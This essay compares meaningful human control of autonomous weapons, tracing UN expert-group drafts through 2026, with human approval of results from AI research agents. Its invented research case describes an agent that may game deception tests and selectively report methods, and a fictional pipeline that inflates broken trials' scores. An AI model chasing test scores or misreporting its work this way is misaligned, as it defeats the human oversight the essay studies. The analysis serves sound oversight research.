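# Lethal Engagements and Research Findings as Objects of Human Control

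## Human control over weapons and the demand for it in AI research

Meaningful human control is a standard for autonomous weapons, machines that can find and strike a target without anyone approving the strike. It requires people to exercise substantial, informed control over a machine's use of force, so pressing a button because the machine advises it is not enough. Campaigners proposed the standard in the 2010s, and diplomats at the United Nations have argued over it, or weaker versions of it, ever since. Scientists now make a similar demand of AI systems that do research, especially research on building other AI systems. They ask that a human approve what the system proposes and that the approval be more than a formality.

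Lethal engagements and research findings differ a good deal as objects of control. A lethal engagement, meaning one use of force by a weapon against a target or group of targets, happens at a particular place and time, and usually somebody sees it. A research finding is a claim, measurement or method that other people or systems may rely on. It has effects for as long as anyone builds on it, and the harm from a bad one may be delayed, diffuse and hard to trace. Some parts of the weapons standard may therefore carry over to research, while others developed around battlefield conditions and don't apply well elsewhere.

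### Article 36's premises and elements

Article 36, a British not-for-profit that works for public scrutiny of weapons, coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks". It set out the idea in *Key elements of meaningful human control*, an April 2016 background paper for a meeting of experts in Geneva. The experts met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

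The paper rests on two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who simply presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise substantive control. Having a person in the process is therefore not enough, since their role may be nominal.

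Critics complained that "meaningful" was vague. Article 36 replied that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until somebody worked out what the control consists of. That is a fair answer, but it makes the definition depend entirely on the four elements that follow. Each is a control condition, a requirement that must hold for human control to count as meaningful.

The technology has to be predictable, reliable and transparent. A predictable weapon responds in ways its users can expect. A reliable one is not prone to failure and, when it does fail, does not cause the outcomes its designers wanted to avoid. Transparency requires only that practical users can understand how the weapon works.

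The user also needs accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use. A commander has to know which objects the weapon will treat as targets, including unintended ones, and who and what else is in the area. The commander must also know how the weapon applies force, because a heavy warhead with a wide blast and a narrow projectile with no fragments put different people at risk.

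The next element is timely human judgement and action, with the potential for timely intervention. Information about a battlefield becomes outdated, and if a weapon operates for long enough, somebody may need to be able to stop it.

Finally, there has to be a framework of accountability. It should cover the commander and the wider system of people who make and maintain the weapon and supply the information.

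The paper's most useful reasoning concerns predictability. Article 36 treats predictability as partly a property of the machine, but more fundamentally as a property of how the machine interacts with a particular environment, so the same weapon may be predictable over open sea and unpredictable in a town. In environments of equal complexity, a larger area and a longer period of independent operation therefore mean less predictability and so less control. Over time, people and vehicles enter or leave the area, and the commander's intent may change after the launch. On this account, control comes in degrees that depend on space and time.

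Article 36 did not say how much control is enough. It gave the example of a weapon that strikes individual vehicles in a group. Using it may be reasonable if the vehicles are in a reasonably bounded area that the commander knows. As the area widens, the commander knows less about it, and at some point a legal assessment becomes unreasonable, but existing law does not settle where that point is. Under the law, such assessments apply to an "attack", which may include several engagements. Article 36 feared that autonomy would expand what counts as one attack until human judgement over it became meaningless.

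It also insisted that machines do not apply legal rules. They carry out a process whose results a human commander anticipates, and the law addresses the commander. People can make the same mistake when they talk as if an AI system that reports a finding had taken responsibility for it.

### The UN text, from December 2025 to November 2026

States have since tried to turn ideas of this kind into agreed wording. The convention's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems worked from 2024 to 2026 on a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised as talks went on. In GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version of 18 December, the word "meaningful" is absent. The group asked instead for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", so that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. States should ensure it through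 measures that include these five:

- A. Operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command and control, with a human assessing the legal obligations and with due regard for ethical considerations.
- B. Make sure that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects, including by restricting the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements the weapon may undertake on its own.
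- C. Make sure that the system cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning.
- D. Make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or build in a mechanism by which it destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself.
- E. Keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and restrict its use to military objects.

Measure B turns Article 36's argument about area and duration into an instruction. The December text also contained a ban on using such weapons where nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as the law of war requires. Other provisions covered legal reviews, realistic testing, training, understandable interfaces, and steps against automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine's output. The worry about the "fire" button concerns the same bias. The group agreed that responsibility "cannot be transferred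 to machines".

The group adopted its final report by consensus, officially on Friday 4 September 2026. The UN machine transcript of the last day shows the chair proposing to stop the clock, and the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the result as non-binding and reports that Washington sought flexibility on issues including the exercise of human judgement.

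The text kept a requirement of human judgement and control. According to the machine transcript in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, In den Bosch listed the contents at a preparatory meeting the following week as a characterisation of the weapons, the requirement of control and human judgement with measures for exercising it, steps to reduce risk across a weapon's life, and provisions on accountability. A measure on mission parameters also seems to have stayed in, because Türkiye put on record that it does not rule out autonomous functions within parameters a human has already authorised. Türkiye also said it understands the references to control as setting no new legal standard and not requiring constant direct control at every phase of use.

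Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the December text's references to design and development and to ethical considerations were cut, and that its legal scope was narrowed from international law more broadly to the law of war alone. (The chair's summary uses the phrase "international law applicable in armed conflict", which may be slightly broader.) Human Rights Watch blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for weakening the text.

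A day earlier, the chair had removed a paragraph on manufacture, to the regret of Austria, Brazil and Belgium. He explained, according to the machine transcript of 3 September in the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already have. Part of measure E had been dropped before the final session began. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross objected that the July draft no longer restricted the weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Other objects can change status before a strike. For example, a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be a civilian bus again by the time the weapon hits it.

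The words "predictable", "reliable", "traceable" and "explainable" were not in the December text. By July 2026 the draft included them as requirements on how the weapons operate, and the ICRC called that paragraph essential. On 3 September the chair conceded that some delegations did not regard them as agreed legal terms, and he tried to save them by adding explanations. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version omits them. The chair afterwards described a requirement that people *can* understand the use and anticipated effects of a weapon. He had softened that wording too, arguing that actual understanding is difficult to ensure. Of all the changes, the omission of the four words bears most directly on research, because Article 36 had listed the qualities of the machine first, and a laboratory would want those qualities first from an AI system whose results it means to use.

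The group also adopted a working characterisation of the systems under discussion. A system falls under it because of what it "is capable of", whatever its designers intended. The chair distinguished a specific group of targets that personnel have determined, such as a particular formation, from a class of targets within which the system decides what to strike. Giving a weapon a class of targets does not take it outside the characterisation. In 2016, Article 36 had proposed a definition that covered only systems lacking the necessary human control. The states instead defined the systems by their abilities and made human control a separate requirement for those who use them.

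The Seventh Review Conference of the convention, which met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until early on 21 November, gave the experts a new mandate for 2027 and 2028 to continue developing an instrument, according to the Turkish news outlet Anews. A recommendation on its legal form is due in 2028, and the instrument may or may not become a binding protocol. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that some delegations objected to the verb "negotiate" and the conference settled on "develop". The coalition Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries that had voiced support for a treaty, but the convention works by consensus. In a statement that Anews quotes, the ICRC regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

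The weapons debate has thus produced a fairly detailed list of control conditions, no binding rule, and no agreement on the adjective.

### AI systems in AI research

The demand for human control in research is newer and much less developed than the demand for control over weapons. An AI research agent is an AI system that carries out research tasks, such as running experiments, writing code and reporting results, with limited human direction. The best figures on how much these agents do are self-reported by the companies that build them.

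Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stated in *When AI builds itself* in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Code is only part of research, and the share Claude writes does not show who chose the experiments. In September 2026 the company gave a more relevant figure, estimating that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind that estimate, which is a reason to treat it with caution.

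OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had achieved an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks worth a few days of a skilled researcher's time while people direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported the same month that more than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks of four to eight hours still needed a person to step in. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

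An independent check from July 2026 was less encouraging. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers reviewed the two results and rejected both. Two cases are few, and newer models have appeared since. Still, these reviewers were unusually well placed to judge because they had worked on the same questions themselves. A reviewer inside a company doesn't have that advantage when a new finding concerns a question nobody there has answered.

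Scientists had asked for a human check well before these figures existed. In March 2024, a group from China and the West, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety and agreed on a set of red lines. One of them rules out AI systems that copy or improve themselves unless people explicitly approve the step and help to carry it out. This demand corresponds to Article 36's first premise, that a machine should not act without any human control. It barely addresses the second, since a person can explicitly approve something without understanding it. Requiring assistance goes further because people must take part in the work, but the scientists did not specify how large a part.

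In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), Joshua Clymer and colleagues observed that the criteria for meaningful human approval remained unclear. They proposed four minimum safeguards for when AI agents do much of the work of AI development. One was that developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained, tested and shown to be safe, even as those processes become automated. This condition on information closely resembles Article 36's second element.

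The conditions proposed for human control over weapons are easy to restate for AI research. The research agent should be predictable and its methods open to inspection, the person who approves its finding should have accurate information, someone should be able to intervene in time, and somebody should be accountable for the result. But Article 36 argued for several of these conditions from facts about weapons, in particular that they operate in an area for a period. Where such a fact has no counterpart in research, the argument for the condition may not apply.

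### Two cases and a test

Two invented cases make the comparison concrete.

In the drone case, an officer sends an autonomous drone against fighting vehicles. She restricts it to a square four kilometres on a side, limits it to ninety minutes and three strikes, and loads a target profile for armoured vehicles. Reconnaissance that morning showed an enemy column in the square and no civilians. The drone itself chooses which vehicles to hit and when, so it falls within the expert group's characterisation. She can call it back by radio.

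In the research case, a company asks an AI research agent to find a way of reducing deceptive answers, in which a model misleads its user about something it has the information to get right. This is alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend and to check that they do. The agent tries several changes to the training process, runs the experiments and writes a report. It reports that one method removes the deceptive answers, which fell from nine in every hundred to none in the tests. The head of the team reads the report, asks two questions, gets sensible replies and approves the method. The company then uses it to train its next model.

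The officer and the team head are both competent and mean well. If the team head were careless, the comparison would only show that careless people control things badly, which is also true of officers. It is unclear whether the method removed the deception or only taught the model to give honest answers on the tests.

Lethal engagements and AI research differ in pace, and most worries about AI research focus on pace. Agents produce code and results faster than anyone can read them. But more reviewers or a slower schedule could solve a shortage of reading time, at least in principle, so the shortage does not show that the control conditions are unsuited to research. The test for each condition is therefore whether it would still fail if the research were slow and people had ample time to review it. Failures that would remain reflect a structural difference between an engagement and a finding,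 while the others are due to speed.

Suppose that the team head approved the method without reading the agent's code, because there were forty thousand lines of it and the decision was due on Monday. Article 36's condition that the user understand the technology was not met. If she had six months and two colleagues, they could read the code and rerun the experiments. The condition would then come much closer to being met, so that part of the failure was due to speed. More time would not help with Measure B's limit on geographical scope, because waiting longer to approve the method does not limit where people will use the next model.

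The test needs a limit on what "at leisure" means. With unlimited time, somebody might invent a way to read deception directly from a model's internal workings, and then hardly any difference would count as structural. Here, "at leisure" means that reviewers can take as much time as they want before they approve, using the methods they already have. It does not include developing new science or watching the model for years after release. This is still far more time than any company's schedule allows, so a condition that passes the test may well go unmet in a real laboratory.

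## What human control is meant to achieve in each case

Nobody can judge a control condition without knowing its purpose. The officer in the drone case can call her drone back by radio, which helps if a civilian bus drives into the square. The ability to recall it does little for someone who objects to machines choosing whom to kill, because the drone still makes the choice unless she steps in. Conditions that guard against mistakes may therefore make sense in research even if conditions that address worries about killing do not.

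### Four purposes of control over weapons

Advocates of human control over weapons have at least four aims. They want to ensure that people bound by the law of war carry out their legal duties, to protect civilians from machine errors, to have someone answerable for unlawful killing, and to keep the decision to kill with a human being.

The law requires those who plan or decide on any attack to distinguish civilians from combatants, refrain if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and take feasible precautions. The ICRC, in *Autonomous weapon systems & the dictates of public conscience* (2017), treated compliance with this law as the minimum that human control must secure, and ethical concerns as a further requirement. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that states may come to treat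 a machine's probabilistic output as a substitute for legal assessment, and that civilian protection would then gradually weaken. This could happen even if the output were usually right, since a high probability that an object is a tank does not settle whether destroying it justifies the danger to people nearby.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, drew three human roles from the legal and ethical arguments about these weapons. One is the "fail-safe actor", who is meant to stop a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or causing excessive damage. They argue that even if machines without fear or anger one day obeyed the law of war better than soldiers on average, as the roboticist Ronald Arkin had suggested they might, they would not do better in every situation, because machines and people err in different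 ways. In tests, image-recognition systems have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, errors that a human operator would easily avoid.

The "accountability attractor" is a person with enough control over the weapon for a court to hold her criminally responsible if it breaks international law. War crimes require intent or knowledge. If a weapon kills civilians because of a bizarre perceptual error, the commander can plausibly claim she could not have foreseen it, while the programmers, manufacturers and weapons reviewers can each say they played only a limited part. Then nobody is guilty of an act that would have been a war crime if a person had chosen the target.

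The philosopher Susanne Burri thinks this worry goes away if commanders deploy such weapons only where they can tell that the conditions for permissible killing hold. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that commanders often can't tell. Israel's Harpy NG can fly over an area for up to nine hours in search of radars to destroy, and in that time the enemy may move a radar next to a school. Amoroso and Tamburrini also reject the proposal that the state should pay for all damage to civilians, because compensation does not replace a criminal conviction, in which a court declares the act wrong and punishes an individual for it.

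As a "moral agency enactor", human control ensures that decisions about the life, physical integrity and property of people in a conflict, including enemy soldiers, come from human intention. Asaro (2012) had already argued, in *Human rights, automation, and the dehumanization of lethal decision-making*, for a duty not to delegate the authority to initiate lethal force to a machine. Human Rights Watch argues that machines cannot understand the value of a human life and that their algorithms reduce people to data points. Burri compared an autonomous weapon to a lion, which shows no disrespect to the animal it hunts. Amoroso and Tamburrini think this comparison confuses checking whether someone is a legitimate target with valuing that person's life. They cite the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who finds it disrespectful that in a fundamental sense nobody decides whether the target should live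 or die.

The dignity objection would remain even if autonomous weapons made no errors, as a Human Rights Watch report quoted by Common Dreams points out. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, want campaigners to emphasise dignity partly for this reason. Better technology could overcome the argument that the machines can't recognise civilians, and that argument also suggests that using them against combatants is acceptable. Sharkey (2018) is more cautious because dignity is an ambiguous concept and other weapons compromise it too, so she advises opponents not to rely on it exclusively. That is sensible advice for a campaign, but dignity still explains why many people would want a human decision behind even a perfectly accurate weapon, which arguments about error can't explain.

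### Why the purpose matters

Davidovic (2023) argues in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI* that calls for human control often don't say what the control is for, although its design depends on the answer. She lists five purposes: safety and precision, responsibility and accountability, morality and dignity, democratic engagement and consent, and institutional stability. She does not list compliance with the law of war as a separate purpose.

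Davidovic thinks that if the purpose is safety, the person's role should depend only on evidence of what works best. The person may take the final decision, oversee the system or control only its deployment, and some users need to know little more than when not to trust the system. If the purpose is to assign responsibility, institutions have more freedom in choosing the person, but that person needs enough of an explanation to form a justified belief. Dignity sets a stricter requirement, which on most accounts is that a human must be the final link before a death. Consent requires that the people affected can challenge the result, as when a prisoner contests the risk score in a parole decision. Institutional stability may require only the appearance of control, such as a backup driver who makes a self-driving car no safer but reassures pedestrians.

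Davidovic (2025), in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, later called for a careful taxonomy of the ways people can control military AI. Amoroso and Tamburrini, by contrast, want people to fill all three of their roles whenever anyone uses a weapon, although the form of control may vary with the weapon and its use. Their strictness makes sense for weapons, which raise several concerns at once. In a field where only one of those concerns applies, copying all the conditions would add pointless requirements. Leaving the purpose unstated can also make control too weak. For example, a company could have a manager sign every finding unread, which might reassure the public without catching any errors.

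### The purposes in research

The dignity objection does not apply to research findings. The research agent's report on its training method has no target and does not decide whether anyone lives. Heyns (2017), writing on the human rights to life and dignity, limited his concern to force against people. The ICRC, in *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), thought that ethical concerns might also limit some weapons aimed at objects, depending on the danger to human life. The officer's drone strikes vehicles, but the vehicles have crews, so the objection still applies to it. This difference would remain even if the research were slower, because a finding would still have no target.

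A bad finding can still kill people, for example if a model trained with the new method gives a patient false information about a drug, but the finding does not select the patient. Davidovic mentions end-of-life decisions and the distribution of medical resources as cases outside war where dignity may be a reason for human control. If a hospital handed such decisions to an AI system, the objection would concern the decision about the patient, regardless of whether a human or an AI had done the underlying research.

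The law of war requires the officer's side to make the legal judgements for each attack. No comparable body of law requires a person to judge each research finding before others rely on it, and the team head approves the finding under whatever procedure her company has.

Some research rules also require human approval. The most familiar example is the review of research on human subjects. In the United States, the federal regulation known as the Common Rule requires a review board to weigh the risks to participants before a study begins. The board is not supposed to consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. If the research agent had tested its method on volunteers, the board would have considered their consent and safety, and the design of the study so far as it affected them. It would not have ruled on whether the method worked, because its duty is to the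 participants.

Review of dual-use research, meaning work that others could misuse to cause harm, comes closer to examining the content of a finding. The policy that the United States adopted for research institutions in 2014, since superseded, covered work with fifteen listed biological agents and toxins that could be expected to have one of seven listed effects, such as making a pathogen spread more easily. Under such a policy, reviewers may ask scientists to be careful about what they publish. However, the danger comes from correct results, because a method for making a virus more transmissible is a threat only if it works. The team head has the opposite problem, since her company will be in trouble if the method *doesn't* work. Rules on scientific misconduct do concern false results, but they apply to the researcher's conduct and generally exempt honest error. None of these rules makes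 anyone legally responsible for judging whether each finding is sound, and most alignment research involves neither volunteers nor pathogens.

Human control is meant to catch errors in both cases, but in research this purpose has less support from others. If a weapon became more accurate than any human supervisor, the legal duties and the dignity objection would still be reasons to keep a person in charge. On Davidovic's account of safety, the team head belongs in the process only if her presence makes the findings more reliable. If another AI system caught more errors than she did, and she caught none that it missed, concern about errors would give no reason to keep her. Amoroso and Tamburrini's point about different kinds of error suggests that people will often add something. That is reasonable to expect, but in research it needs evidence. The school bus example may be too encouraging,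 because a soldier can see at a glance that a bus isn't an ostrich, while the team head can't tell so easily whether a model has stopped deceiving people.

Answerability carries over to research in a weaker form. Approving a false finding in good faith is not a war crime, so research has little need for an accountability attractor in the strict sense. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, distinguishes accountability, which makes someone an appropriate target of blame or sanctions, from answerability, which means being able to explain and justify what was done. Answerability is more useful for research because, when a method fails, the company needs somebody who can explain why it accepted the finding, what the tests covered and which doubts it set aside, whether or not anyone deserves punishment.

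Human control over the direction of research is arguably more pressing than human control over the direction of a war, because an AI research agent's results influence what a company studies next and, in AI research, how it builds its next system, whereas a drone cannot change which country its operators are fighting. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) identifies two ideals in the standard: that individuals keep control and responsibility within complex technical systems, and that society keeps some control over technological development. Article 36's demand for control over individual attacks belongs mainly with the first ideal. The red line on AI systems improving themselves, which scientists agreed in Beijing, fits the second better.

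*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) distinguishes distal reasons, which concern why a system adopts a strategy, from proximal reasons, which concern how it applies the strategy. The distinction comes from work on automated driving and may help here. A company could have people decide the distal reasons, such as the aim of building models that do not deceive, and let the agent choose the experiments. OpenAI describes roughly this division for its research intern, with people setting the priorities.

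The division is less secure than it looks because, as Kozlovski emphasises, reasons do not always single out one best option. Suppose one training method removes slightly more deception and another leaves the model more helpful, and the company's reasons do not rank one above the other. If the agent drops one method and reports only the other, it has settled a question of direction through its choice of experiments, and the team head may never learn that there was a choice.

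### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions for control that are general enough to apply in both cases. It adapts these conditions from a philosophical theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if it comes from a decision-making process that is their own and responds to reasons.

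The first condition is *tracking*: a system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. For the facts, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven drew on Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which asks what someone would have believed if the world had been different. Suppose a commander uses a system to find out whether children are at a target. The system tracks that fact if two statements hold:

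- If children were present, the system would indicate that they were.
- If no children were present, the system would not indicate that they were.

The system must also adjust its behaviour when the commander's moral reasons change. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for systems that work with probabilities, so these adjustments need only be reliable enough for the purpose.

One example is a classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It gave good results, but only because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

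The finding in the research case may have the same defect. The agent would have reported success whether the method had removed the deception or merely taught the model to answer honestly on the tests, because the measured rate would have fallen either way. The report therefore doesn't track whether the deception is gone, even if it happens to be true. The agent also doesn't fully respond to the team head's reasons, since she wants an honest model and the agent has pursued a low score.

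The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand its capabilities and possible effects, and also to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for what it does. Both must be true of the same person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will take responsibility for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Everyone means well, and nobody satisfies the condition. The same could happen in a laboratory if the engineers who built the research agent knew that it tended to chase test scores, and the team head, who answers for the result, did not. (Tracing in this sense looks for a person who understands the system, ideally before anything goes wrong. Working out which finding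 caused a later harm is a different task.)

Neither condition refers to an area or a period, because both concern the relation between a system and the people behind it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that control does not require closeness in space or time, and they extended their account to self-driving cars. Kozlovski describes the framework as "domain neutral" and lists applications to surgical robots, medical diagnosis and smart homes. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of physicians' attitudes to computerised decision support, uses the two conditions to discuss systems that give advice, which is closer to a research finding than a missile is. The conditions do not require good aims. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies both of them. By the same reasoning, a company that wanted only a model that passed its tests could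 have its research under control.

Wood (2026) thinks tracking is too strict a requirement. An owner controls a thermostat even though it cannot respond to the fact that a colleague with a medical condition is coming to the office and needs it warm. If the colleague falls ill, the owner has used that control badly. Wood adds that international law does not require weapons to track reasons. He thinks people can control a weapon that nobody supervises after launch by constraining it beforehand through its range, sensors, target settings, and place and time of use. For example, a commander whose anti-tank weapon cannot distinguish a tank from a bulldozer should keep it away from farmland and building sites, or use it at night when the farmers are at home.

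This reply is strong for weapons, since a commander can often make up for what the machine fails to notice by choosing where to send it. It works less well for research. The owner of a thermostat picks the temperature in advance, and the officer picks the kind of target, but the team head uses an AI research agent because she does not know the answer, so she cannot specify the correct result beforehand. She can restrict the agent's computers, data and running time, but an agent that stays within those limits may still give her a false finding. Tracking is too strict a requirement for a thermostat, but it is close to the minimum she needs from a report she intends to act on.

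## What a person approves: an attack or a finding

The officer approves an attack. It is harder to say what the team head approves, because the agent's report contains experiments, claims, a method and a recommendation to use it, and her signature could cover any or all of these. A person can judge something properly only if she knows what it includes. The law of war roughly defines what an attack includes, but there is no agreed definition of what a research finding includes.

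### The attack as a unit of judgement

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on international armed conflicts, defines attacks in Article 49 as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Three later articles set out what people must judge before they launch one. Article 52 allows attacks only on military objectives. An object counts as one if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Article 51 classes an attack as indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective. Article 57 requires those who "plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions, including doing everything feasible to verify the objective, and to refrain if civilian harm would be excessive. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that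 the objective is not military.

These rules tie the judgement to a particular objective at a particular time. The officer cannot decide once and for all that armoured vehicles are fair targets. She has to judge this column, in this square, on what she knows this morning, and judge again if she wants to attack another column tomorrow. The campaign group Article 36 infers that a machine, however capable, may not go on from one attack to the next without fresh human judgement, and may not set its own military objective.

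The size of the unit being judged can also change the verdict. Suppose the drone's third strike would hit a vehicle parked against a farmhouse with a family inside. The strike might be excessive on its own, because one vehicle has little military value, but the same deaths might look acceptable as part of an attack that destroys a whole column. Some states have declared that they take the wider view. The United Kingdom's statement, in the ICRC's *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom*, defines the military advantage as the advantage expected from the attack "considered as a whole". Australia made a similar declaration, reproduced in the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank. Article 51 of the treaty limits this view. A bombardment is indiscriminate if the attacker treats several clearly separated military objectives in a town, or in a similar concentration of civilians,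 as a single objective.

Article 36 fears that autonomy will stretch what counts as a single attack, because armed forces plan at several levels, from the local and tactical to the strategic. If commanders made legal judgements only at the top level, they could find a large operation permissible on its broad expected results even though it contained many individually unlawful strikes. When a drone can hunt for a week across a province, it becomes convenient to call the whole week one attack. The commander would still make a legal judgement at the start, but it would cover so many unknown events that it would barely assess any of them. Article 36 doubts that national reviews of new weapons would catch the problem, because the weapon would already have weakened the tests that reviewers apply.

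The trend gives some support to this worry. The ICRC (2026) finds that armed forces have generally used autonomous weapons against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and often under supervision, but are now loosening these limits on targets and locations.

Nobody has settled what counts as one attack by an autonomous weapon. *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack* (2024) describes the attack as the basic unit for many targeting duties and notes that people interpret it differently. The Asser Institute's *Balancing military and humanitarian interests* gives an example from the researcher Jonathan Kwik. At noon a commander activates a weapon against a tank platoon, and it fires seven shots at four tanks. At three o'clock the same weapon fires six shots at four tanks guarding a city's main routes. This could count as two attacks (one for each activation),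 eight (one for each tank) or thirteen (one for each shot). Kwik would use a scale that, according to the Asser Institute, takes account of closeness in time and space.

States also disagree about when the judgement has to happen. Varella (2025), in *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS*, recorded Germany's view that people will mostly exercise control before the weapon selects and engages its targets, and Australia's view that control during selection and engagement is not always necessary. Human Rights Watch insisted on control at the time of the attack, because the balance between civilian harm and military advantage can change quickly. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, adds that armed forces select targets by narrowing a pool of candidates in stages, so it may be unclear which stage contains the decision.

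All of these disputes concern the edges of the unit. Whichever way one counts Kwik's example, there were thirteen shots at eight tanks.

### Five candidates in research

A comparable unit of approval in research would have to be consequential enough to be worth approving and small enough for a person to judge. The officer's attack on one column in ninety minutes meets both requirements reasonably well.

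The smallest thing a person could approve is one experimental run, in which the agent changes something in the training process, trains a small model and counts its deceptive answers. A colleague can check a run fairly well by reading its settings and repeating it. But one run supports few conclusions, and checking runs one at a time misses faults in the set as a whole. Suppose the agent tries forty changes, none of which helps, and each has an independent one in twenty chance of looking helpful by luck. The chance that at least one looks helpful is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. If the agent reports only that one, the finding will be false even if every run was done correctly.

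Approving a single claim seems more promising, because a claim is either true or false, but the report supports two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that deceptive answers disappeared in the tests, which the team head can verify but which matters little by itself. The second is that the method removes deception. The company will act on this second claim, and she cannot verify it with existing methods.

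The team head could judge the agent's whole report, as journals judge whole papers, since it is short enough to read in an afternoon. But other people may take only parts of it, such as the test questions the agent wrote or a single training setting, without needing the conclusion she approved. Her approval also does not cover methods the agent tried but left out of the report.

The method itself has consequences, since the company will train its next model with it. But whether it works may depend on the model, and people can keep finding new uses for it, so nobody can judge it once for every case. "Use this method on the next model" is a narrower proposition. Like a decision to attack, it specifies an object, a purpose and a rough date, and it comes closest to an attack of all the candidates. But it covers only one use of the finding, so the next team that wants the method will need to make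 its own decision.

The company's whole research programme on deception is at the far end of the range. It matters because it determines whether the company believes its models are honest. A board can sensibly approve the programme's aims and budget, but treating that as approval of the results would repeat the mistake Article 36 describes at the strategic level. A programme can be sound overall and still contain a false result on which the next model depends.

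With a year to spare, reviewers could check all forty runs, and perhaps much of the programme, but they still could not verify the claim that matters most. Extra time would not help the team head limit the stakes either. The officer can make her attack smaller by allowing the drone one strike instead of three, but the team head cannot lower the stakes by approving a smaller piece of a finding, because they depend on what other people do with that piece.

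### Adoption without a decision

All these candidates assume that somebody decides to accept the finding, and often nobody does. A colleague who needs a quick test for deception copies the agent's questions. Another team's agent reads the report and adopts one of its settings. An engineer adds the method to the shared training code as an option, and some months later it becomes the default because most people have switched it on. Each step is small and sensible, but by the end much of the company relies on a finding that nobody has formally accepted.

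*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes a fictional case of this kind, which an AI model drafted. A team builds software that tries many training configurations, gives each a combined score and automatically passes the best model version to a queue that other teams use. The team chose a single score because separate checks had stalled too many trials. An auditor asks what happens when a trial stops early, and the team lead answers that the software leaves it out. In fact the software fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed trials, so a broken trial can outrank a finished one, and nobody in the room knows whether this has already happened.

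An invented case can't show how often findings spread this way, and the evidence from real laboratories is anecdotal. In July 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, placed the company at a stage that Bodkin and colleagues summarise as automated development in which people manage only by exception, stepping in when something looks wrong. Bodkin and colleagues also quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more.

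Weapons do not come into use this way, because someone launches the drone and an investigator can later ask who it was. A rule might close some of the gap, but giving research reviewers more time would not, because they examine only what someone brings to them.

### Units made by rule

A defender of human approval can answer that lawyers defined the attack as a unit, so research managers could do the same for findings. Lawyers disagree about what "attack" covers, however, so the unit is partly a matter of convention. Christof Heyns, Stuart Casey-Maslen and Thomas Probert argue, in the Lieber Institute's *The Definition of an "Attack" under the Law of Armed Conflict*, that the treaty's definition governs only the conduct of hostilities. In the rules that protect hospitals and cultural property, they think "attack" should also include seizing a hospital or stealing its equipment, even without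 an act of violence.

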